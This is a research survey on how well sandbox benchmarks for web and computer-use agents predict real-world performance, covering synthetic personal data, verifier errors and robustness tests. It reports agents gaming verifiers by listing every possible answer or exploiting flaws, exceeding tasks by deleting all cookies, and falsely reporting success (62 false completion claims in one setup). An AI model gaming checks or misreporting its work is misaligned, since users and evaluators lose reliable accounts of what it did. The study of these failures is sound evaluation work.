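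Some of SentinelBench's generated records are there from the start, while others arrive during the task, which rarely happens in MyPCBench. In one task, Chris wants the agent to watch for a job that requires Kubernetes, a system for running software on many computers, and apply for it. SentinelBench sets the time of the event the agent is waiting for at random, between 10 seconds and 10 minutes after the start. A coding agent chooses and schedules the other events around it. In 20 of the 100 tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it keeps waiting.

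GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks with a tool that waits until the page meets a condition, and 68% when it could only pause for a set time. When Maldaner and colleagues slowed everything down so that tasks could last 40 minutes, the success rates fell to 69% and 56%. With only 100 tasks, the smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one suggests that the timing of invented events can affect the result. Real waits can be much longer, since a builder's quote may take days. The developers acknowledge that their timing is artificial and suggest drawing it from real online systems in future.

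AppWorld (Trivedi et al., 2024) is an earlier design with about 100 fictional people. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, reports that these people have families and roommates, so that tasks can depend on their relationships. They use nine everyday apps, including simplified versions of Amazon, Gmail and Venmo. *ProST* (2025), a study of training small models to work in teams, reports about 370,000 rows of data in 101 tables. That is roughly 3,700 rows per person, less than a tenth of Michael's total, although the two counts may not include the same kinds of record.

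AppWorld's agents write code that calls the apps through 457 functions, and they don't see any web pages. A good result is evidence that an agent can find the right person or payment in linked records, but not that it could do the same through a website.

### Measuring the quality of synthetic data

If a developer has records of real use, it is possible to measure how closely invented ones resemble them. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, propose a set of measures for agents that call software tools. Companies often can't test such agents on real logs, because the logs contain private emails or travel plans or because there are too few of them. In SynAE, each record contains a user's instructions, the agent's replies, its tool calls and the final output. The framework covers three qualities:

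- Validity is the share of records in which the tool calls or output actually do what the user asked.
- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones.
- Diversity is how much the synthetic records differ from one another.

Several of the fidelity measures compare distributions. For example, let $p(f)$ be the share of real tool calls that use tool $f$, and let $q(f)$ be the share in the synthetic data. The total variation distance between them is

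$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_f |p(f) - q(f)|$$

If real agents use a search tool for 60% of their calls, a filter for 30% and a booking tool for 10%, while the synthetic figures are 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance between the two distributions is 0.2, on a scale from 0 for identical use to 1 for no overlap. A similar measure compares which tool usually follows which, because two datasets can contain the same tools in a different order.

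Other measures compare the meaning of synthetic and real records. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Precision is the share of synthetic records that lie near a real one, and recall is the share of real records that have a synthetic one nearby. An invented mailbox containing only believable delivery notices would have high precision and low recall.

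Wang and colleagues also run the same agents on both datasets and compare the agents' success rates and rankings. These comparisons give the same two measures used earlier to compare websites, the score gap and the rank correlation.

For diversity, they use the Vendi score. It starts from a table of how similar each pair of records is. If there are $m$ records, and $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_m$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $m$, the score is

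$$V = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The result is roughly the number of distinct records. Four identical emails score 1, four completely different emails score 4, and two pairs of identical emails score 2 if the pairs have nothing in common.

To test these measures, Wang and colleagues damaged existing datasets in controlled ways. In a set of 225 conversations about tourist attractions, they removed random words and had a model fill in the gaps. As they removed more words, precision, which measures how realistic the data is, fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0, but diversity increased. When they instead duplicated one record many times, precision stayed almost perfect while diversity fell.

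The ranking of agents was more robust, with the stronger agents still tending to come first even when the filled-in conversations led to quite different patterns of tool use. However, there were only three agents, with models of about one, four and eight billion parameters, so their abilities probably differed a lot. The result is weak evidence of whether poor data would put two similar frontier models in the right order.

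Wang and colleagues also show that a simple repair can easily introduce contradictions. They removed most of the conversations about certain kinds of attraction, such as sport, then tried to restore the balance by changing words in the remaining ones. Diversity rose from 0.48 to 0.65, but validity fell from 1.0 to 0.82. For example, a user might ask for sporting attractions and the agent might offer a choice between museums and concerts. Generating new conversations with GPT-4o-mini worked better, with a diversity of 0.70 and a validity of 0.99.

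These results don't measure how realistic Michael's or Chris's accounts are. The experiments used published benchmarks as their "real" data, and Wang and colleagues leave interactive environments to future work. An evaluator can check validity and diversity without real data, but checking fidelity requires real accounts for comparison, which most evaluators don't have.

### What fabricated accounts lack

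Knowing that something is missing from a fabricated account doesn't show that its absence changes the results. The evidence for these two claims differs:

| What is missing | Evidence that it is missing | Evidence that this affects agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental contradictions | Follows from how developers generate the data | Only argued |
| Clutter | One documented case of developers removing it | Only argued |
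| Years of history | Clear for small accounts, less so for Michael's | Weak and mixed |
| Other people's reactions | Clear from the design | Only argued |
| Realistic timing | Acknowledged by SentinelBench's developers | Some, from the 40-minute tasks |
| Real stakes | True by definition | Only argued |

MyPCBench's developers deliberately included contradictions in its data. In a real calendar, a dinner might remain on Friday after the guests agreed by text message to move it to Saturday. This kind of mistake is less likely when one program writes both records from the same description. Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest partial score, 76.1%, on tasks that involve reconciling several sources, but it scored almost as low on long tasks with several steps, so this is weak evidence that contradictions lowered its score.

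In one SentinelBench task, the agent had to report any message about a failure in a website's payment system. Some of the background messages were complaints about the checkout page, which might have had the same cause. Maldaner and colleagues replaced these messages because they made the right answer unclear. That was sensible for scoring, but real mailboxes are full of such messages, and a user would still expect the agent to deal with them.

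A long history might make tasks harder because there is more to search, or easier because it gives the agent more examples of what the user likes. In the original MyPCBench tests, Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 82% of the tasks that required it to infer a habit from many records, but only 54% of those that required a single fact. These groups contained just 11 and 13 tasks, respectively, and differed in other ways. Other researchers have varied the content of apps directly, which is a better way to measure its effect.

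The simulated people in these accounts hardly react to the agent. SentinelBench's messages arrive on schedule whatever the agent says. MyPCBench can optionally have a language model answer chat messages in character, but only if the evaluator supplies an OpenAI API key.

No real money moves either, for example when the agent pays Michael's colleague Pam a hundred dollars. Jang and colleagues point out that Michael's data aren't sensitive, so the benchmark can't reveal behaviour that appears only when an agent handles private information. They warn against treating a high score as permission to use an agent on real accounts. A model might also behave differently if it detects that the data are fake.

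### A persona that the model already knows

Jang and colleagues chose Michael Scott partly because coding agents could use their knowledge of *The Office* to produce a lot of consistent data. That knowledge could also help the agents being tested. Their instructions clearly identify Michael by giving his name and his email address at Dunder Mifflin, his fictional employer.

In one task, the agent must find Michael's Dunder Mifflin colleagues among his contacts and invite them to a fan club. A model that knows The Office could list most of them before opening the app. With an ordinary user's contacts, it would have to work out who the colleagues are from job titles and messages. Knowing the programme might also help it guess which Holly the user means when asking it to book dinner, or whether an email is joking or serious.

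Familiarity with the series would help a model less with questions about Michael's bank balance or usual tip, because the answers aren't in the show. It could even mislead the model. In the series, Michael eventually moves to Colorado with Holly, but in MyPCBench he still lives in Scranton in 2026 and is planning a romantic dinner with her.

An evaluator could measure the effect by creating a second version with unfamiliar names and places but the same bookings, payments and relationships. If $S_{\text{famous}}$ and $S_{\text{unknown}}$ are an agent's success rates on the two versions, then

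$$F = S_{\text{famous}} - S_{\text{unknown}}$$

is the advantage of knowing the character. Jang and colleagues don't report such a test, so the size and even the direction of the effect are unknown. The test should be fairly cheap, since their program can build a new persona from one new file, although someone would also have to change the names in the tasks and scoring criteria.

### Why evaluators seldom use real accounts

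Evaluators could fill most of these gaps by testing agents on volunteers' own accounts. But a volunteer can't consent on behalf of the friends, colleagues and perhaps doctors whose messages are in the mailbox. If the agent uses a model on a company's servers, it sends screenshots of those messages to that company. If the evaluator publishes the account's contents so that others can repeat the test, nobody can reliably withdraw them later.

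Real accounts also keep changing. Even if an agent only reads, new messages will have arrived by the time the next agent is tested. An evaluator could copy the account into a sandbox and restore it before each run, but this wouldn't solve the problem of consent. Volunteers could instead run the test privately and share only the scores, but then other researchers couldn't check them.

A few collections of real personal records are public. The best known is the Enron email collection, which an American energy regulator released while investigating the company after its collapse in 2001. The version researchers mostly use has about half a million messages from around 150 employees, many of them senior managers. They include forwarded jokes, unanswered questions and half-finished arguments, which are difficult to invent convincingly.

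Evaluators could use the collection as a reference to test the fidelity of a fabricated mailbox. With measures like those in SynAE, they could check, for instance, whether the invented messages are too similar in length or too likely to receive a reply. They could also load one employee's messages into a replica email app and ask an agent to search them.

The Enron email corpus can't replace a whole set of personal accounts because it lacks the employees' matching bank transactions, shopping orders and travel bookings. The usual version also has no attachments. Language models may have seen the messages during training, since the Pile, a widely used public training dataset from 2020, includes them. The employees never chose to publish their correspondence. Some later asked for messages to be removed, and the collection's maintainers deleted them.

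## Audits of the scoring: how often a pass or a fail is wrong

Any mistake in a sandbox score carries over into a comparison with live sites. Suppose an agent really completes 70% of the tasks in a sandbox and 50% of matching tasks on live sites, but the sandbox's verifier credits it with only 60%. The gap then looks like 10 points instead of 20, and the sandbox appears to predict live performance better than it does.

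A verdict can be wrong in several ways:

- A false pass is a task that the verifier marks as completed although the agent didn't complete it.
- A false failure is a task that the agent completed but the verifier rejected.
- A broken task is one that nobody could complete as supplied, for example because a website it depends on has changed. A failure on it is no evidence about the agent.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turn these problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main requirements are that the verifier should pass an agent if and only if it completed the task, and that an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first requirement and seven the second.

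### False failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 public recordings of runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs, including all those the models disagreed on.

The auditors judged 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases (10.7% of all verdicts), the agent had completed the task but was marked as failing, and in seven (4.7%), the task was broken. The 95% confidence interval for the overall error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%.

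| Benchmark | Failures examined | Agent had succeeded | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks involving images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

One WebArena agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the verifier marked its answer as a fail. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

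WorkArena's verifier checks records in the ServiceNow platform, which is probably more reliable than comparing the wording of an answer. But 24 runs are too few to be sure. If 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

The judges also disagreed about how often the verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude's figure was 7.7%, while one of the human groups put it at 20.2%. These runs were harder to judge than average because they included every disagreement between the models. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found eight false failures instead of 14, and Claude found six instead of ten.

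The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it depends on how good the agents are. Most of the web recordings came from runs by older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If a verifier missed 10% of real successes and made no other mistakes, an agent that truly completes 30 tasks in 100 would get 73 failures, of which three are wrong, or about 4%. An agent that completes 90 would get 19 failures, of which nine are wrong, or 47%. A large share of the strongest current agents' failures could therefore be the verifier's mistakes.

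A more recent model gives similar results on WebArena. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from the benchmark, under two step limits and with or without written hints for each task, and had people review the failures. Depending on the set-up, the reviewers overturned 9 to 14 failures, or about 8% to 11% of them, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. Common causes of the wrong fails were correct answers in the wrong format and successful changes that the verifier missed.

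These corrections can affect conclusions about what helps an agent. For GPT-5.5 without the hints, almost all of the apparent harm from extra steps came from the scoring. Before the review, it passed 49 tasks with 15 steps and 43 with 25. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57.

### False passes

Dong et al. and Gan et al. examined only failures, so their results can't show how many passes were wrong. The best evidence on wrong passes comes from *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), the source of the older web recordings. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models as successful or unsuccessful, including both official passes and official failures.

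The experts judged that 83.8% of the runs that the benchmarks' own rules passed were real successes (the rules' precision). On WebArena, precision was 79.0%, so about one pass in five was wrong. The rules recognised only 55.9% of all real successes (their recall). False failures therefore outnumbered false passes, and the official scores were too low overall. Some of these errors are differences of opinion, since two experts who labelled the same WebArena runs agreed on 89.3% of them.

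Zhu and colleagues found some of the causes of WebArena's false passes. When the verifier searches an answer for required text, it ignores everything else, so an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. The language model used as a judge accepted an empty reply on tasks where the right response was "N/A". It also made plain mistakes, such as accepting 45 minutes plus 8 as the time it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, when the reference answer is 63 minutes.

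They estimate that such faults raised agents' WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Gan and colleagues found that scores were too low. Both findings can be true because WebArena's verifier wrongly passes some runs and wrongly fails others, and each team looked for only one of these errors. Which error has the larger effect depends on the agent.

A different sort of false pass, in which the agent does damage outside its task, matters more in a real account. For example, an agent could pass OSWorld's task of deleting Amazon's cookies by deleting every site's cookies. Zhu and colleagues point out that the benchmark's verifiers don't look for such damage, so the problem extends beyond this task.

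### Broken tasks and repaired benchmarks

Some OSWorld tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. This lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, on this section by 28 percentage points.

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, after about ten people spent roughly two months on more than 300 reported problems. Where possible, they changed the verifier rather than the task, so that scores would stay roughly comparable. For example, one task asks the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The revised verifier accepts the result whether or not the agent also changes the empty line between them. For tasks on live sites, the lab updated the checks, routed some traffic through proxies to avoid blocking, and replaced heavily protected sites with similar ones.

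Epoch AI reviewed every task in a later version, after the repairs, and judged that about 10% still had serious errors. In one, the reference answer to a calculation was 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another specifies a hire car from the 10th to the 11th of the month but no pick-up time, yet the verifier requires noon. Other checks were too lenient. When a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, an agent passes by zooming out to any lower level, even an unreadable 10%.

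Epoch AI also found that many instructions were ambiguous but still valid. For instance, a request to align a text box to the right could refer to the box or to the text inside it. An agent may operate the software perfectly and still fail because it guessed the wrong meaning, whereas in real use it could often ask the user.

Dong and colleagues also took their OSWorld recordings from the repaired version, so the 2025 repairs missed or introduced the eight false failures in their sample. The best agents now score between 85% and just over 90%, and faulty tasks could easily account for a difference of a few points between them.

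Some teams have made their own corrections to WebArena. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes a computer-use agent, corrected 71 tasks, in one case changing the expected number of orders from 24 to 21. Such corrections make a team's score more accurate but harder to compare with other teams' scores.

In *WebArena Verified* (2025), El hattami and colleagues reviewed all 812 WebArena tasks and rewrote the scoring. An agent must now return its answer in a fixed format that includes whether it was retrieving information, changing something or just opening a page. A program converts dates, prices and similar values to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" match. It also checks a recording of the browser's network traffic to see what the agent did. On the agent they tested, the changes reduced false failures by about 11%.

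The new checks also catch some false passes. ServiceNow's documentation for the release, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of an agent that opens the right page but never reports the information the user asked for. The original verifier could pass this, but the new one fails it. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests, checks written in the original style similarly passed some invented or badly formatted answers that the network recordings exposed.

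| Fault | Benchmark | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Passes for listing every possible answer | WebArena | WebArena-Verified no longer searches for required text |
| Mistakes by the language-model judge | WebArena | WebArena-Verified doesn't use one |
| Wrong reference answers | WebArena | Reviewers checked all 812 tasks |
| Checks broken by changes to live sites | OSWorld | Many repaired in 2025, but about 10% of tasks still used live data at Epoch AI's review |
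| Valid alternative solutions rejected | OSWorld | Many now accepted, though Dong and colleagues still found some rejected |
| Damage outside the task ignored | OSWorld | Not among the repairs that XLANG Lab lists |

Gan and colleagues used WebArena's original verifier in 2026, long after the corrected one was available. New faults can also appear after a repair. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 of WebArena-Verified's 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 would not download.

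Better scoring doesn't make the environment more realistic. In February 2026, WebArena-Verified's maintainers released smaller copies of the sites, which still log the agent in automatically, according to ServiceNow's *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*.

### Scripts and other ways around the interface

An OSWorld score only partly measures how well an agent can use a mouse and keyboard on ordinary programs, though many people read it that way. Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, a person would probably use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can edit the file directly with a few lines of code.

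The official leaderboard reproduced by Yutori separates agents that have a dedicated channel for running code from those that don't. Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, is in the group without one. Agents in this group can still open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for handling spreadsheets, although its harness had no tool for running code.

If the user only wants the blanks filled, a script is a legitimate solution, and often faster and more reliable. But the pass inflates the score when the task requires a particular method, such as editing a picture with a specific program's built-in features, and the verifier checks only the finished file. It also does so when somebody uses the score to predict performance where the shortcut doesn't exist, such as on a real bank's website. An agent's success in editing spreadsheet files with a script is weak evidence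 that it could correct the same figures through a website's forms.

An agent can also pass by deliberately exploiting a flaw in the verifier, and such a pass is no evidence that the agent can do the task.

### Scoring the steps as well as the result

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides its 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and the agent has to complete the earlier ones before the later ones. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the whole run and decides which subgoals the agent completed. An evaluator can then distinguish an agent that failed at the first subgoal from one that failed at the ninth.

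Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, which Wang and colleagues compare with 83.4% on OSWorld. The benchmarks use different tasks and scoring methods, so the 7.7-point difference doesn't measure how many of OSWorld's passes were wrong. The 75.7% is the share of tasks on which a language model judged that the agent had completed every feasible subgoal. The 83.4% is the share on which the final state passed a set of programmed checks. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro use an average of 3.45 applications instead of 1.34, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. The two scores may also be for different models, because Wang and colleagues elsewhere attribute the 83.4% to "the top Opus model", and it matches the score published for Claude Opus 4.8 in June.

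To measure OSWorld's scoring errors, an evaluator would have to apply both methods to the same runs.

The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most whole tasks, at 77.7% compared with 74.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but Luna, a much cheaper model, completed 93.2% of the feasible subgoals compared with 86.7% for Opus.

The judge in OSWorld-Pro agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. But a task counts as complete only if the judge marks every feasible subgoal as complete. If its mistakes were independent, it would judge all the subgoals correctly on only about 58% of tasks with nine subgoals, since $0.941^9 \approx 0.58$. The real figure is probably higher, because mistakes tend to occur together on confusing tasks. Some mistakes also leave the final verdict unchanged.

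### Correcting a reported score

If an evaluator knows a verifier's precision and recall for a group of runs, it is simple to estimate the true success rate. The reported rate multiplied by precision gives the share of runs that the verifier correctly passed. Dividing by recall then adds back the successes it missed:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

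In Lù and colleagues' overall figures, 83.8% of the verifier's passes were correct, and it passed 55.9% of the runs that really succeeded. At those rates, if the verifier passes 20 of 100 runs, about 17 of the passes are right and three are wrong. Those 17 are 55.9% of the real successes, so about 30 runs succeeded and the verifier missed 13 of them. The true success rate is therefore about 30%, not 20%.

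An evaluator shouldn't reuse the same precision for a much better agent. Precision rises with ability even if the verifier stays the same, because a better agent produces fewer real failures that could pass by mistake. It is safer to use the share of real successes that the verifier passes, $s$, and the share of real failures that it passes, $f$. If $R$ is the reported rate and $T$ is the true rate, then

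$$R = sT + f(1-T), \qquad \text{so} \qquad T = \frac{R-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose an audit shows that five of a benchmark's 100 tasks are broken. The verifier passes 90% of real successes and 5% of real failures. An agent passes 57 tasks and fails all five broken ones. Removing the broken tasks gives $R = 57/95 = 60\%$. Correcting for the verifier's errors then gives $(0.60 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05)$, or about 65%, eight points above the original 57%.

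The same verifier can overrate a weak agent and underrate a strong one:

| Reported rate, without broken tasks | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 17.6% |
| 50% | 52.9% |
| 80% | 88.2% |

The verifier understates the differences between agents here but keeps their order, provided that $s$ and $f$ are the same for every agent. If one agent gives short answers and another adds explanations that confuse the verifier, the weaker agent can score higher. An auditor therefore needs to check a sample of passes and a sample of failures from each agent. Live scores need the same checks, with error rates measured on live runs.

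## Experiments that add real-world conditions to a sandbox

A gap between sandbox and live scores doesn't show whether slow connections, redesigned pages, pop-ups or login forms caused it. In a sandbox, an experimenter can add one condition at a time and have the same agent attempt the same tasks with and without it. The effect of a condition $c$ is then

$$\Delta_c = S_{\text{unchanged}} - S_c$$

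where $S$ is the success rate. An agent that completes 50 of 100 tasks on the unchanged site and 40 with pop-ups has lost 10 points, or a fifth of its successes. The second figure is often better for comparing experiments, because an agent that completes only 12% of its tasks can't lose more than 12 points.

Agents often get different results on two identical runs, so part of any difference after a change to the sandbox may be chance. If an agent attempts $n$ tasks before and after the change, and then fails $l$ that it had completed and completes $g$ that it had failed, its success rate drops by $(l-g)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{l+g}/n$. With 15 tasks lost and 5 gained out of 100, the drop is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4.5. Having people attempt the changed tasks also helps, because the change may have made some of them impossible.

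### Network faults and server errors

*WAREX* puts a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agent's browser and the site. The proxy decrypts the site's responses, delays or replaces some of them and passes on the rest. It therefore works with existing benchmarks without changes to the agent or the site. Success rates changed little when the proxy was added without any of these faults.

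The main tests used GPT-4o on 660 WebArena tasks (all except those on the map), REAL's 112 tasks and WebVoyager's 643. To imitate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then showed an error page. To imitate a server error, it returned code 500, which indicates a general fault on the site. A person would normally refresh the page in either case, so the experimenters also tried telling the agent to do so.

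| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent mostly gave up after a network error, taking an average of 3.2 steps compared with 12.6 normally. The WebVoyager agent kept trying for longer than usual but still failed. Its harness sends it to Google when a page doesn't work, which helps if one site is down but not if the whole connection seems to be broken.

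The instruction to refresh removed almost all of the loss on WebVoyager, which suggests that the agent could do the tasks but didn't reload the page unprompted. The instruction helped much less on WebArena and didn't help with network errors on REAL. The size of the gain for WebVoyager's server errors is uncertain because the paper's text gives a much smaller figure than its table. Training may also help. The 2026 version of *WAREX* reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery raised its error recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms.

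Delaying a site's scripts affected the sandboxed copies more than the live sites. WebVoyager's live pages load many scripts, so delaying a few requests made almost no difference. The pages in WebArena and REAL load far fewer, so each delay was more likely to break something the agent needed. A fault can therefore look more serious in a sandbox than it would be on the real site.

The proxy can also change the page itself. In one test on REAL, it added a pop-up offering free bitcoin, with a button leading to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of the 112 tasks.

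*AgentHeal* (2026) points out that tests like these assume the page the agent needs is still reachable. Retrying doesn't get an agent past a login wall, a CAPTCHA or a paywall, so the agent may have to find the information elsewhere.

### Changes in appearance and content

In *OpenApps* (2025), Ullrich, Su and colleagues tested seven agents on six small apps they wrote for the purpose, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* notes that these apps lack the full functions of commercial products. The 15 tasks are short, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list. The agents saw the apps in their default version, with a dark theme, in black and white, in an ornate font, in German, and with long, misleading or adversarial descriptions. The experiment took more than 10,000 runs.

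These are the average success rates when only the appearance changed:

| Agent | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Ornate font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 69% | 77% | 76% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 5% | 42% | 43% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 21% | 12% | 29% | 23% |

The performance of the two strongest models hardly changed. GPT-4o did slightly better, probably by chance, in a font most people would find harder to read. UI-TARS almost stopped working in the dark theme. It received only screenshots, whereas GPT-4o and Claude also received a text description of the page.

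In the experiment's best-known result, Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version. The range covers changes in content as well as appearance and excludes tasks the model never completed in any version, which is why it starts so far above the 21% in the table.

The long descriptions roughly approximate the clutter of real accounts. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app unrelated to its task in 3% of runs with the default content, but in 40% to 45% when the descriptions were long or adversarial. Claude, however, forwarded a message successfully in 22% of attempts with the default content and in all attempts with long descriptions. That task had only a few attempts per version, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of longer text in general.

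### Failed clicks, pop-ups and changed rules

In OpenApps, a click always does what the agent expects. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also interfered with clicks in *StressWeb*. They generated ten websites, checked them by hand and ran eight models on 149 tasks, first on the unchanged sites and then with six kinds of disturbance. Computer science graduate students also did the tasks and passed every check in every setting.

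| Setting | Checkpoints passed, average of eight models | Average steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.9% | 7.0 |
| Redundant and disguised page code | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random 35% of the time | 46.1% | 10.3 |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double-click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 7.8 |
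| Some buttons need a double-click, with no notice | 26.2% | 7.7 |

A checkpoint is an intermediate result, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so the share of tasks completed in full is probably lower. Bai and colleagues can adjust the strength of each disturbance, but they report results for only one moderate level, so the experiment doesn't show whether, for example, doubling the number of failed clicks would double the drop in performance.

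Random failures lowered the models' scores by about 8 points, while unannounced double-clicks lowered them by about 28, probably because an agent can get past a random failure by trying again. If each action works 65% of the time, repeating it until it works turns 7 steps into about $7/0.65 = 10.8$, close to the 10.3 that people needed. Repeating a single click on a button that needs a double-click achieves nothing, so the agent has to work out that the rule has changed. Many models used 90 or more of their 100 permitted steps in the double-click setting.

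Double-clicks had the largest effect in the experiment, but they are rare on ordinary websites. Some online file managers use them to open files. Pop-ups are much more common, and they lowered performance by about 11 points.

The models' reports of their own success also became less accurate. Reported successes exceeded actual successes even on the unchanged sites, and reached 5.3 times the actual number under the changed click rules.

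### Older and newer versions of the same site

A replica keeps its original design even though live sites may be redesigned. *TimeWarp* tests the effect of redesigns using three sites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. The articles, products and tasks are the same in every version. The older versions may have a search box at the bottom of the page or no table of contents, and one modern version has pop-up advertisements. People completed 97.1% of the tasks on every version.

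The agents used small open models, and each result is an average over three runs. How much the version mattered depended largely on how the agent saw the page:

| Model | What it receives | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Simplified text version of the page | 19.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B | Screenshot with numbered elements | 2.6% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3 12B | Simplified text version of the page | 15.2% | 21.7% |
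| Gemma-3 12B | Screenshot with numbered elements | 7.4% | 14.8% |

When Qwen worked from screenshots, it did worst on the oldest version, even though older pages tend to have simpler code. The gaps between best and worst look larger than the effect of a typical redesign because they compare the two extremes among six versions.

Training on one version can make an agent less adaptable. Without training, Qwen-3 4B completed 22.0% of the tasks on the oldest version and 18.8% on version five, which represents current design. After training on the oldest version only, its completion rate rose to 23.0% on that version but fell to 9.7% on version five. Training on the first five versions worked much better, and the model completed 29.7% of the tasks on the sixth, which it hadn't been trained on. An agent trained on a single frozen copy of a site could therefore improve in the sandbox and get worse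 on the current live site, but varying the copy's design seems to reduce this risk.

### Changed controls and mistaken reports of success

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) can change one part of a page at a time, whereas a redesign usually changes many at once. Its six Russian-language mock sites include a shop, a hotel search and a rail booking service. In one version of a rail task, the agent picks the date from a pop-up calendar, while in another it has to enter the date in the right format in a plain field. Both versions have the same instruction and conditions for success.

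The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 copies, of which 82 change exactly one control or switch the site to a dark theme. The published results combine the originals and copies in one score, so they don't show how much a different calendar or menu affects performance. Scoring the two groups separately would make it possible to measure this.

The results do show how often agents are wrong about having finished a task. Each site logs events, such as adding an item to the basket or choosing a ticket type, with their details. A program compares this log with the events the task requires, and the test software separately records whether the agent declared the task finished.

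| Model and harness | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% |

The first row has the largest gap between reported and actual completion among the 24 combinations tested, at 41 points. GPT-5.6 Luna reported finishing all 152 tasks but had completed only 90. The other 62 reports were false, and users of real accounts normally have no event log to check such reports against. The same model's reports were almost accurate overall in OpenHands, which suggests that the harness caused much of the problem. Gemini in OpenHands completed 18 tasks without reporting that it had finished.

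Both figures come from the same runs, so this gap doesn't come from moving from a sandbox to a live site. It matters for transfer because a user who relies on the agent's report and doesn't notice the mistakes can get a much worse result than the benchmark score suggests.

The harness also affected how many tasks the agents completed. GPT-5.6 Luna's confirmed success rate ranged from 59.2% to 79.6% across five harnesses. Each combination ran only once, but the 20-point range is larger than the effect of most disturbances in StressWeb. A model may therefore perform very differently in a product other than the one tested, even on the same website.

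### Making the agent log in

*WebHarbor* includes a test of what happens without WebArena's automatic login. Four small models attempted 226 WebArena tasks with automatic login, then again with the username and password in the instructions instead. They had up to 50 steps per task.

All four models have about four billion parameters and come from the same base model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. OpenWebRL-4B-SFT learned from demonstrations. OpenWebRL-4B and WebHarbor-4B started from OpenWebRL-4B-SFT and then learned by trial and error, OpenWebRL-4B on live sites and WebHarbor-4B on replicas.

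| Model | Automatic login | Logs in itself | Drop in points | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
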